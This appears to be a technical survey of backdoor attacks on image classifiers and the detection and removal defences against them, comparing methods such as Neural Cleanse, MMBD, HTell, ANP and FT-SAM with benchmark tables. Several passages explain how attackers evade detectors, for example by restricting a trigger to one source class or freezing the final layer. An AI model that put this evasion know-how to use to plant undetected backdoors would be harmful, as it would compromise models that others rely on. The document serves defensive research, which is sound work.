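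They trained ten backdoored models for each attack and compared them with ten clean ones. They ran each detector five times per model and counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right target class. They used roughly the lowest poisoning ratio that gave an ASR of about 90%. The table shows the percentage of runs on CIFAR-10 in which each detector succeeded, with the poisoning ratio in brackets. The Blended trigger here is a faint 3×3 patch, and the chessboard trigger is a very faint pattern over the whole image.

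| Detector | Clean models flagged | BadNets (0.1%) | Chessboard (0.5%) | Blended (5%) | WaNet (5%) | Input-aware (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28 | 90 | 100 | 82 | 26 | 44 |
| Neural Cleanse + CSO | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 74 |
| PT-RED | 38 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 46 | 4 |
| PT-RED + CSO | 28 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 12 |
| Unicorn | 48 | 54 | 52 | 76 | 56 | 34 |
| BTI-DBF, low threshold | 100 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 32 |
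| BTI-DBF, high threshold | 60 | 12 | 60 | 48 | 20 | 32 |
| MMBD | 14 | 82 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 76 |
| MMBD + CSO | 4 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 84 |

Neural Cleanse does well on BadNets and badly on WaNet, as expected. Its perfect score on the chessboard is more surprising, because it searches for a small mask and the chessboard trigger covers every pixel. A network that reacts to a very faint pattern across the whole image may also react to a strong version of it in a small area, which Neural Cleanse could then find. PT-RED's results are closer to what its design suggests, with 100% on the chessboard and 0% on BadNets.

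The flexible searches raise many false alarms. BTI-DBF always outputs a target class, so on its own it would flag every model as backdoored. Yang and colleagues added the two thresholds so that it could classify some models as clean, but even with the high threshold it flagged 60% of clean runs and missed most BadNets models. Its inventors reported 100% on BadNets at a poisoning ratio of 5%, where the trigger leaves a stronger trace in the model. Unicorn's inventors reported 95% at that ratio, compared with 54% here.

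MMBD is the best of the older methods on WaNet and Input-aware, and CSO cuts MMBD's false alarm rate from 14% to 4%. Miller and Kesidis also helped to invent MMBD, so these results are not independent. Each attack has ten models, so missing one lowers a detector's detection rate on that attack by ten percentage points.

On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse found the target in 72% of runs for WaNet, the same as for BadNets, but in only 10% for Input-aware. On a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, it found every BadNets target but also flagged 90% of clean runs, so an alarm there is almost no evidence of a backdoor. MMBD with CSO found all the WaNet targets on both datasets, with false alarm rates of 14% on GTSRB and 12% on Tiny ImageNet, but it found Input-aware in only 36% and 28% of runs, respectively.

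Part of the difference between triggers may come from the network architectures. Yang and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18 for WaNet and Input-aware on all three datasets, but ResNet-18, MobileNet or ResNet-34 for BadNets and Blended.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model assign images from every other class to the target class. An attacker can exploit this by making the trigger work on only one source class. When WaNet attacks on CIFAR-10 were limited in this way, Neural Cleanse and MMBD found none of the backdoors, and MMBD with CSO found them in 20% of runs.

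A simple one-class BadNets attack still left traces in other classes, where the trigger unintentionally sent 54% of images to the target. Yang and colleagues reduced these errors by adding the trigger to some training images from those classes and keeping their correct labels, which requires no control over training. With wrongly and correctly labelled triggered images each making up 0.1% of the training set, the unintended errors fell to 25% while the ASR stayed at 92%. Detection by Neural Cleanse fell from 94% to 48%, and by MMBD with CSO from 96% to 70%. When they raised the correctly labelled share to 0.3%, MMBD with CSO detected only 46%.

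Clean-label attacks can also escape detection. In a case study with ten poisoned models per setting, Abad and colleagues detected BadNets and AdvDoor across architectures but missed Narcissus. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues detected Narcissus in 16% of runs with MMBD and 56% with MMBD plus CSO. Correct labels can't fully explain the misses, because both versions of MMBD detected every model with SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to the image.

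Narcissus makes its trigger resemble the target class inside the network, so a method that suppresses the class's own features might also suppress the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested for this weakness with a different attack, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target. MMBD with CSO still succeeded in at least 90% of runs. When the attacker controlled training and taught the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly, MMBD with CSO found only 40% of the backdoors, and plain MMBD found none.

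### Probing the final layer

Searching for a trigger in every class is slow. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that Neural Cleanse, which works this way, needed more than 24 hours for a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet. Their own detector, HTell, took about 12 milliseconds per model on average because it examines only the final layer, without searching for a trigger.

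A trigger shifts an image's features, and the final layer has to turn that shift into the target label whatever the original image showed. Yu and colleagues argue that training achieves this by enlarging or distorting the region of feature space that belongs to the target class. Random points should then land in that region unusually often. HTell tests this as follows:

1. Pass noise images through the network to see what range of values the final layer receives.
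2. Draw random feature vectors, uniformly between 0 and 1 if the values are never negative, and usually from a normal distribution centred on zero otherwise.
3. Feed these vectors directly to the final layer, and average the probability it gives to each class. For PreAct-ResNet18, use the root of the summed squares instead of the average.
4. If the highest result exceeds a threshold, flag the model and name that class as the target.

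On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell had a TPR of 99.03% and an FPR of 2.11%. Yu and colleagues compared it with slower detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models:

| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98.96% | 1.72% |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% |
| Neural Cleanse | 56% | 14% |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.64% |
| MMBD | 35.1% | 19.4% |

The rates for Neural Cleanse come from its results on each of the four datasets. The paper's overall TPR, 47.19%, must be an error, since it is lower than the rate on any of them. The comparison doesn't break the rates down by trigger, but Yu and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets and failed on more complex attacks.

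MMBD's poor results are hard to reconcile with the CSO experiments. In a separate test of eight patch triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Yu and colleagues found that MMBD detected 25% of 32 backdoored models and flagged 10% of 20 clean ones. Yang and colleagues found that it detected BadNets in 82% of runs on the same dataset and architecture, even though their far lower poisoning ratio should have made detection harder. The teams trained their networks differently and used different patches, but neither paper explains so large a gap. Each team's own method outperformed MMBD.

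HTell runs quickly but needs preparation. Although it uses no images from the suspect model's dataset, Yu and colleagues first trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its settings and thresholds. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to do something similar.

For clean-label attacks, which may not enlarge a single class's region, a version of the method compares the final layer's responses with the average responses of clean models. It detected all 22 Narcissus models and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones, but it can't identify the target class.

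An attacker who knows about HTell can train a clean model, freeze its final layer and plant the backdoor in the earlier layers. This attack reduced HTell's true positive rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while lowering the model's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probing one block earlier raised the true positive rate to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

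### Reading the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues look for backdoors in the early layers of vision transformers. These networks cut an image into tiles and pass them through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a shared representation. A final classifier then compares this representation with one direction for each class. An early layer whose weights already point strongly toward one class is suspicious, because the network should need more processing to recognise an ordinary object.

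For each class, the method measures how well its direction lines up with the output weights of the first few layers, and adds up the values above a threshold t. It then compares the two highest class scores:

Z = (highest − second highest) / max(standard deviation of all scores except the highest, t)

A model with Z above 3 counts as backdoored. The test takes about a minute and needs no images.

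On BackdoorBench's ViT-B/16 models, WaNet and the colour-coarsening attack Bpp were easy to detect, SSBA was often borderline, and the patch attack TrojanNN was undetectable. One would expect nearly the reverse order from Neural Cleanse. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise a faint change spread over the image early, because it can do so in each tile separately. It recognises a patch at a fixed position later, because it must identify particular content in a particular tile and pass the information on. They report Z-scores for different thresholds and numbers of layers, but no detection rates, and all the models they list were backdoored. The results therefore show which triggers produce a signal in the early layers, but not how often a clean model would produce a similar one.

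Another approach is to train a second network to recognise backdoored weights. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) represents a classifier as a graph whose nodes are channels and whose edges carry the weights between them. A metanetwork, which is a network that takes other networks as input, processes the graph and predicts whether the classifier has a backdoor. The paper's hierarchical version first processes individual channels, then merges each layer into one node and continues on the much smaller graph.

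The researchers trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each of three attacks, with poisoning ratios between 5% and 50%. Each model had a clean twin trained with the same settings and random seed. They kept each pair together in either the training or the test data so that a metanetwork couldn't use the shared settings as a clue. Their Blended trigger is again a small faint patch. The table gives AUROC.

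| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of each layer's weights | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The flat metanetwork works on BadNets but is no better than guessing on Blended and WaNet. Simple statistics detect both of those triggers almost perfectly, so the weights do contain clear traces of them. On Blended, the flat metanetwork flagged every model, so it probably failed because of how it learned from a small training set. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues think the statistics do well because they overfit less.

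These near-perfect scores come from an easier task than the one facing someone who downloads a model. In the tests for individual attacks, the metanetwork had already been given examples of backdoored models with the same kind of trigger, architecture and dataset. Neural Cleanse and MMBD get no such examples, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't supply them.

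## Removing a backdoor or keeping it from forming

A defender who suspects a backdoor can discard the model but may have no replacement. Repair usually starts from a small set of clean images, such as the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images available to defenses in BackdoorBench. None of them carries the trigger, and the backdoored model already labels nearly all of them correctly, so training on them tends to change the network little. Most removal methods are designed to overcome this problem. A defender who controls the training can instead try to stop the network from learning the trigger.

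### Fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning (FT) continues training on clean images to try to remove the network's response to the trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, looked at why this can fail. They fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes through the clean images, and ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Most weights in the last convolutional layer had barely moved. The gradients were tiny, and no larger for the neurons that respond to the trigger than for the rest.

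Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the backdoored model twice, starting from the same weights each time. The first run produces a "teacher" model. The second run adds a penalty for differences between the model's attention maps and the teacher's. These maps show where in the image a layer responds strongly. If the first run leaves the backdoor in place, the second trains the model to match a teacher that is still backdoored.

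Zhu and colleagues also noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, disturbs those weights most:

min over w, max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ

Here L is the loss on the clean images, ε is a change to the weights w, T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, and ρ limits the size of the change. At each step the defender finds the ε that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient at w + ε, and uses that gradient to update w. Dividing by T lets a weight of 2 move twenty times as far as a weight of 0.1 for the same share of the limit ρ. The gradient is also larger than in plain fine-tuning, because the disturbed network fits the clean images less well.

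Feature shift tuning (FST), which Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, replaces the final layer with random weights w and then trains the whole network to minimise

L + α⟨w, w₀⟩

where w₀ is the old final layer and the length of w stays fixed at the length of w₀. The inner product is large when the new layer points in the same direction as the old one. The penalty pushes it elsewhere, so the earlier layers have to produce different features if the network is to keep classifying correctly.

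### Pruning suspect neurons

Fine-pruning (FP) relies on clean and triggered images activating different neurons. It removes neurons that barely activate on clean images, stopping when accuracy has dropped by a set limit, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. It should fail when the same neurons respond to both kinds of image.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes. The defender searches for small changes to the neurons' weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored network, these changes tend to push clean images into the target class. To find the neurons responsible, the defender learns a mask over the neurons that limits this damage while preserving accuracy, then prunes those with the lowest mask values.

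CLP prunes a network without using any images. A trigger is a small change to the input that must have a large effect on the output, so some channels have to amplify it. CLP calculates from the weights how strongly each channel could react to a change in its input, and prunes channels far above the average for their layer. In tests on networks with a clean accuracy of about 62%, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that CLP reduced ASR to below 1% for BadNets and WaNet and to 9.52% for Blended. Clean accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on Blended, 14 on WaNet and 27 on BadNets, whose trigger is a white square.

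### Unlearning a trigger

Neural Cleanse (NC) first reconstructs a trigger, as described for model detection. To remove the backdoor, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. If the search finds no suspicious class, NC returns the model unchanged.

I-BAU doesn't need to identify a target class or recover the real trigger. It solves

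min over θ, max over δ of the average of L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ is a single pattern added to every clean image x. The defender finds the pattern that causes the most errors, trains the network to give the correct label y in spite of it, and repeats. In a backdoored network, something resembling the trigger is a likely answer to the search, since few other patterns mislead the network on almost every image. The updates also take into account that the worst pattern changes as the weights change.

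### Defences during training

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on networks learning a trigger faster than they learn to recognise objects. With BackdoorBench's settings for CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train on the whole poisoned dataset for 20 epochs (passes through the data), while keeping the loss from settling much below 0.5.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images.
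3. Train on the remaining images for 60 epochs.
4. Train for 20 more epochs to increase the loss on the 500 images.

ABL doesn't have to find every poisoned image, but the ones it sets aside must be poisoned, or its last step will make the network unlearn ordinary objects. In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues confirmed that networks learn poisoned images quickly in most of the settings they tried, but found that the loss on BadNets images fell more slowly than on clean ones. They suspect that the random alterations applied to training images often damage the small BadNets patch.

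Decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) first trains the network's feature layers without labels, because the wrong labels connect the trigger to the target class. It uses self-supervised learning, in which the network learns, for example, to match altered copies of the same picture. A frog with a trigger should then have features similar to those of other frogs. When DBD trains a classifier on these features, a frog labelled "aeroplane" should have a high loss. DBD discards the labels of the suspicious, high-loss images and finishes training with the remaining labels.

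A newer idea is to let the backdoor form in a part of the network that the defender can remove. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a branch of two or three convolutional layers that runs alongside the main network from the input to the classifier. Early in training on CIFAR-10, the branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network under five attacks. Penalties then push the two towards different features and predictions, and the defender deletes the branch when training ends. The method needs no clean data. Like ABL, it depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the objects, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main network may compete with the branch to learn a complex trigger.

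All of these training-time methods assume that the defender runs the training, but a real WaNet or Input-aware attacker would need to control it. Benchmark scores for ABL and DBD against those two attacks therefore come from an artificial case in which the defence replaces the training process the attack was designed for.

### Results by trigger

The table gives ASR / C-Acc in per cent for CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning ratio of 10%. The first eight rows come from the 2022 edition of BackdoorBench by Wu and colleagues, and the mean DER is calculated from those rows. The last three rows come from the FT-SAM experiments of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, which used BackdoorBench's default attack settings but started from backdoored models with different scores.

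| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.03 / 91.32 | 99.92 / 93.47 | 89.73 / 91.25 | 97.86 / 92.88 | 98.26 / 90.67 |
| FT | 1.48 / 89.96 | 96.11 / 92.78 | 17.10 / 93.48 | 74.79 / 92.14 | 1.72 / 93.12 |
| NAD | 2.14 / 89.87 | 97.69 / 92.17 | 22.98 / 93.17 | 77.40 / 91.91 | 1.68 / 93.18 |
| FP | 57.13 / 91.31 | 99.26 / 93.17 | 1.09 / 91.46 | 83.50 / 92.54 | 0.04 / 91.74 |
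| ANP | 0.73 / 84.17 | 2.19 / 86.58 | 0.43 / 85.73 | 0.39 / 86.54 | 1.64 / 90.36 |
| NC | 1.27 / 89.05 | 99.92 / 93.47 | 7.53 / 91.80 | 0.58 / 90.99 | 0.76 / 92.61 |
| ABL | 0.00 / 83.32 | 0.73 / 77.30 | 0.00 / 83.19 | 0.00 / 80.79 | 90.16 / 63.19 |
| DBD | 1.28 / 89.65 | 99.98 / 69.91 | 6.61 / 80.90 | 99.51 / 63.50 | 8.54 / 78.60 |
| *Mean DER of these seven* | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
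| None (FT-SAM experiments) | 93.79 / 91.82 | 97.71 / 93.44 | 98.90 / 92.80 | 97.07 / 92.88 | 98.35 / 94.03 |
| I-BAU | 4.48 / 87.43 | 6.00 / 88.24 | 0.88 / 90.70 | 2.89 / 86.53 | 8.92 / 89.91 |
| FT-SAM | 1.63 / 92.21 | 4.91 / 92.44 | 0.96 / 92.87 | 2.80 / 92.12 | 1.07 / 93.76 |

Blended is the hardest of the five triggers to remove. Five of the seven defences in the upper part of the table leave it working on at least 96% of images, and the two that remove it lower clean accuracy by 7 and 16 points. Only fine-pruning fails to remove BadNets. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast in the 2024 edition, which has more attacks and defences and a poisoning ratio of 5%. Most defences had a high DER on BadNets, but on all four datasets most had a low DER on Blended.

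ANP is the only method in the upper part that brings all five triggers below 3%. ABL matches it on four but fails on Input-aware, where the backdoor survives and clean accuracy drops by 27 points. One would expect this if ABL had set aside mostly clean images and then unlearned them. DBD fails on Blended, SSBA, LF and SIG, whose patterns all cover the whole image. Without labels, a network groups images by whatever they have in common, and an overlay may be prominent enough to bring the poisoned images together in feature space. The classifier would then learn their wrong labels easily, so their loss would not distinguish them from clean images.

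Some of these results changed substantially when Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiments. Blended again survived fine-tuning (82.22% ASR), NAD (55.04%) and NC (84.31%). But fine-pruning reduced its ASR to 8.32%, compared with 99.26% before, and ANP, which had nearly eliminated it, left it at 57.38%. NC also failed completely on WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware, all of which it had removed in the 2022 results. NC changes a model only when its unstable search flags a backdoor, so the ASR after NC tends to be either very low or unchanged.

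The near-perfect results in FT-SAM's row come from its inventors, and other teams found it less effective on Blended. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), also using CIFAR-10, reports that Blended still had an ASR of 49.67% after FT-SAM. I-BAU and NAD reduced it to 2.31% and 3.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to about 81%. Min and colleagues tested a simplified FT-SAM with less clean data, on ResNet-18 at a poisoning ratio of 5%. It left Blended at 40.80% and I-BAU left it at 43.51%, although both methods brought BadNets, WaNet and SSBA below 7%. Their own method, FST, reduced Blended to 3.07%, its worst result among the six attacks they ran at that ratio.

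### Why age and visibility are poor guides

BadNets and Blended are equally old but are at opposite ends of the table. WaNet came four years after Blended and was designed to be hard to notice, yet ordinary fine-tuning removes most of it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues class Blended with the "complex" attacks, although an attacker can implement it with one line of arithmetic.

People who design new attacks often try to fool human inspectors or detectors that search the images for a common pattern. Removal methods mostly work on the network's weights rather than the poisoned images, so the trigger's appearance affects removal only through what the network has learned from it. Even a faint overlay can give the network plenty to learn from.

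How well a network fits the clean images before the repair may matter as much as the trigger. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a network substantially only if the network doesn't yet fit those images well. The 2022 results offer some support. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy for four of that edition's eight attacks (WaNet, Input-aware and the clean-label attacks SIG and LC), which suggests that those networks didn't yet fit the clean images well, and ASR fell to 17% or less for all four. Clean accuracy fell slightly for Blended, SSBA and LF, and all three backdoors still worked on at least 74% of images. BadNets is an exception, because its clean accuracy also fell but its backdoor disappeared.

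The Input-aware results also suggest that backdoors are easier to remove from undertrained networks. In the 2022 results, the Input-aware network started at a clean accuracy of 90.67%, and fine-tuning reduced ASR to 1.72%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues started with a better-trained Input-aware network, at 94.03%, and the same defence left ASR at 65.85%. Undertraining doesn't explain every case, because their WaNet network was also better trained and fine-tuning still removed its backdoor. Even so, WaNet and Input-aware may not be easy triggers to remove. Attackers who use them also control the training, and the low ASR scores may partly reflect networks that weren't fully trained.

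BadNets has a sharp loss on triggered images, which might explain the exception, since a small change to the weights could be enough to break the backdoor. But SSBA's loss can also be sharp, and SSBA survives fine-tuning.

### Clean-label triggers on CIFAR-100

All five attacks in the table change the original labels. Abad and colleagues included one that keeps them, Narcissus, in their tests on CIFAR-100. Two defences, NAD and PDB, reduced ASR to about 1% or less on localised and additive triggers while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. In PDB, the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor during training that is meant to override the attacker's.

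Narcissus was much harder to remove. AIBD and Metasift reduced its ASR the most, but they also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace gave the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. It draws the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part with a newly trained one. Because the Narcissus trigger resembles the target class and the labels are correct, a defence has less contradiction between image and label to exploit.

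Some of the good results for NAD and PDB came against attacks that were weak even without a defence. Undefended, Blended had an average ASR of only 37% to 51% on the three convolutional networks, and WaNet 34% to 48%. Reducing ASR from 45% to 1% is a smaller achievement than reducing it from 99% to 1%, and its DER can't exceed 0.72. NAD and PDB also did worse over the full set of attacks. At poisoning ratios of 5% and 20%, which are too high for Narcissus on CIFAR-100, their average ASR over the other four attacks was still between 20% and 25%. A single attack that still worked almost every time would produce an average like that. It is most likely AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a pattern calculated to mislead a network.

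Even the simplest trigger can defeat a defence. Incompatibility clustering, which tries to separate poisoned from clean data before training, left BadNets, whose trigger is a white square, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8%. A method tested on difficult triggers may therefore not work on simple ones.

### Wrong labels after a successful removal

A defense can achieve a low ASR and still have a poor R-Acc, as Neural Cleanse did in BackdoorMBTI. The table adds R-Acc for some of the successful removals from Wu and colleagues' 2022 results. The last column is the share of triggered images that got neither the correct label nor the attacker's. All figures are percentages.

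| Trigger | Defence | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | FT | 93.12 | 1.72 | 90.53 | 7.75 |
| Input-aware | FP | 91.74 | 0.04 | 44.54 | 55.42 |
| WaNet | FP | 91.46 | 1.09 | 69.73 | 29.18 |
| SSBA | NC | 90.99 | 0.58 | 87.04 | 12.38 |
| Blended | ANP | 86.58 | 2.19 | 61.17 | 36.64 |
| Blended | ABL | 77.30 | 0.73 | 64.52 | 34.75 |

Fine-pruning scored a near-perfect DER of 0.99 on Input-aware, based on ASR and clean accuracy, but the repaired model still misclassified more than half of the triggered images. The trigger doesn't hide the objects, since the fine-tuned model classified 90.53% of these images correctly. Fine-pruning apparently broke the link between the trigger and the target class, but the trigger still causes other misclassifications.

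The cartoon used in Blended may make some objects harder to recognise, which may explain part of the shortfall. It can't explain all of it, because NC removed the Blended backdoor from a different network, VGG-19, and reached an R-Acc of 74.13%, about ten points above the best result in the table.

Attack success rate (ASR) also measures only how often the tested trigger works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that defences that disable the original trigger often leave a backdoor that other patterns can still activate.

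## How poisoning ratio and trigger strength change the results

Most of the scores reported so far come from poisoning ratios of 5% or 10%, where nearly every trigger works. At lower ratios the attacks differ much more, and some barely work. The table gives ASR in per cent for undefended PreAct-ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10, from the 2022 results of Wu and colleagues. SIG and LC (the label-consistent attack) are clean-label attacks, and LF is the low-frequency attack.

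| Trigger | 0.1% (50 images) | 0.5% (250) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 10% (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23 | 50.06 | 74.73 | 88.74 | 95.03 |
| Blended | 56.11 | 93.30 | 94.88 | 99.61 | 99.92 |
| WaNet | 0.78 | 1.12 | 12.63 | 85.50 | 89.73 |
| SSBA | 1.62 | 35.67 | 73.44 | 94.91 | 97.86 |
| Input-aware | 47.32 | 56.06 | 79.18 | 90.20 | 98.26 |
| LF | 12.72 | 75.09 | 86.46 | 98.03 | 99.28 |
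| SIG | 41.27 | 82.43 | 83.40 | 97.09 | 98.27 |
| LC | 4.67 | 18.61 | 90.63 | 99.50 | 99.92 |

The gap between the strongest and weakest attacks grows from ten points at a poisoning ratio of 10% to 92 points at 0.5%. With fifty poisoned images, the Blended trigger, a faint cartoon, works more than half the time. Fifty images with the BadNets patch have no effect, and the network still classifies 93.24% of patched images correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images.

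WaNet needs the most poisoned images, probably because the attacker also trains the network to ignore noisy warps. With few poisoned images, the network apparently learns to ignore the trigger warp too.

### Weakly planted triggers

If a detector's temporary model hasn't learned the trigger, a warped frog labelled "aeroplane" looks like any other mislabelled frog, and the detector has little evidence of a backdoor. A low TPR on WaNet at a 1% poisoning ratio would therefore be weak evidence against a detector. A weak trigger can also make removal look more effective than it is. At the same ratio, the WaNet trigger works on only 0.68% of images after fine-tuning, but it worked on only 12.63% before.

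Wu and colleagues measured how firmly the network learns poisoned images by counting "forgetting events", in which the network classifies a training image correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. The network often forgot poisoned images more times than clean ones at ratios of 0.1% and 0.5%, but often fewer times at 5% and 10%. In the 2024 edition, they found that a stronger trigger has the same effect as a higher ratio, at least for Blended.

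The attacker's choice of images also matters when few are poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three strategies based on a clean model's predictions: choosing the images with the lowest confidence in the true class, the highest entropy, or the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, random selection and the smallest gap generally gave the highest ASR. At 10%, most strategies did about equally well.

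Results at low ratios also vary more between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack ten times at a 0.5% ratio on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so a single run at this ratio is a poor basis for ranking them.

### Why more poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

In the 2022 results of Wu and colleagues, a higher poisoning ratio affects defences in several ways and does not make all of them less effective. The table gives ASR in per cent after the defence, again for CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18.

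| Trigger | Defence | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Activation Clustering | 1.37 | 2.29 | 27.18 | 75.61 | 86.23 |
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.20 | 4.94 | 10.36 | 4.49 | 1.48 |
| Blended | ANP | 24.18 | 53.54 | 37.01 | 11.98 | 2.19 |
| Blended | DBD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 8.04 | 99.99 | 99.98 |
| SSBA | Fine-tuning | 1.41 | 27.97 | 61.32 | 87.46 | 74.79 |
| SSBA | ABL | 6.22 | 45.26 | 56.33 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
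| Input-aware | Fine-tuning | 56.61 | 75.64 | 77.68 | 89.34 | 1.72 |
| LC | Fine-tuning | 4.21 | 10.82 | 87.16 | 96.34 | 11.34 |
| LC | ABL | 8.91 | 11.68 | 11.79 | 99.37 | 0.00 |

The ranking of two defences can reverse as the poisoning ratio changes. At 0.5%, DBD eliminates the Blended backdoor, while ANP leaves it working on more than half of images. At 10%, ANP nearly eliminates it and DBD has no effect. However, DBD also lowers clean accuracy at 0.5% from 93.68% to 71.18%.

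The Activation Clustering filter hardly affects BadNets at a 10% poisoning ratio, but at 0.5% it cuts the attack success rate from 50.06% to 2.29%. The method relies on poisoned images being the smaller group in the target class, which is true at 0.5%, where there are 250 poisoned images and 4,975 clean ones.

When the poisoning ratio is low, a filter can also miss a larger share of the poisoned images and still prevent the backdoor. If it catches four-fifths of 250 BadNets images, the remaining 50 are too few to plant the backdoor. At the same detection rate, 1,000 of 5,000 images would remain, and 500 were enough for an ASR of 74.73%. For Blended, even 50 remaining images would produce a working backdoor.

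ABL does better at high ratios because it works only if the 500 low-loss images it sets aside are poisoned. For LC, Wu and colleagues found that none of the 500 images was poisoned at a ratio of 5%, but all of them were at 10%. The ASR in the table correspondingly falls from 99.37% at 5% to 0.00% at 10%. ABL relies on a gap in loss between poisoned and clean images early in training, and a higher ratio widened that gap.

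Below a poisoning ratio of 1%, ABL can't avoid setting aside clean images. At 0.1%, there are only 50 poisoned images, so at least 450 of the 500 it sets aside must be clean. When Wu and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds, the accuracy of ABL's selection was very unstable, especially at low ratios, and so was the resulting ASR.

ABL sometimes raised ASR. For WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning ratio, ASR was 1.12% without a defence and 75.28% after ABL. The high ASR is not necessarily evidence of a backdoor, because clean accuracy had fallen to 42.48%, and a network that damaged may label many images "aeroplane" whether or not they are warped.

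Surprisingly, ASR after fine-tuning or NAD was lower at a 10% poisoning ratio than at 5% for all eight triggers. Wu and colleagues studied the LC attack to find out why. Before fine-tuning, the network poisoned at 5% correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for the repair, while the network poisoned at 10% correctly classified only 92%. Fine-tuning barely changed the 5% network's activations but changed the 10% network's much more.

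LC is an extreme case, however. The target class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so at a 10% poisoning ratio a clean-label attack alters every image in that class, and the network never sees a clean aeroplane in training. Its clean accuracy on test images drops from 93.29% to 84.59%, about the drop expected if it misclassified nearly all clean aeroplanes. During fine-tuning, the network then has to learn the whole class, and the new aeroplanes directly contradict the learned rule that only images with the trigger are aeroplanes. The same applies to SIG, whose ASR after fine-tuning falls from 96.42% to 2.37%.

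The effect is mostly much smaller for attacks that change labels. When the poisoning ratio rises from 5% to 10%, ASR after fine-tuning falls from 87% to 75% for SSBA and from 99% to 96% for Blended. Input-aware is the exception, falling from 89% to 2%, but its attacker controls training, so how well the network fits clean images depends on more than the ratio. The fit may still explain some of the decline, but the LC result overstates how much a higher ratio usually helps the defender.

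A higher ratio helps ANP in another way, by planting the backdoor more strongly and so making the neurons involved easier to identify. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%. CLP also prunes, but Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after CLP mostly rose with the ratio. They suggest that a higher ratio involves more neurons in the backdoor, so CLP can't remove them all without harming clean accuracy.

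### Results on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues tested poisoning ratios up to 20% on CIFAR-100. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) they measured after several defences, in per cent and averaged over attacks and architectures. Metasift is designed to select a clean subset of the training data. BadExpert detects triggered inputs using a model that preserves the backdoor's behaviour.

| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
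|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 98.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 84.3 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 |
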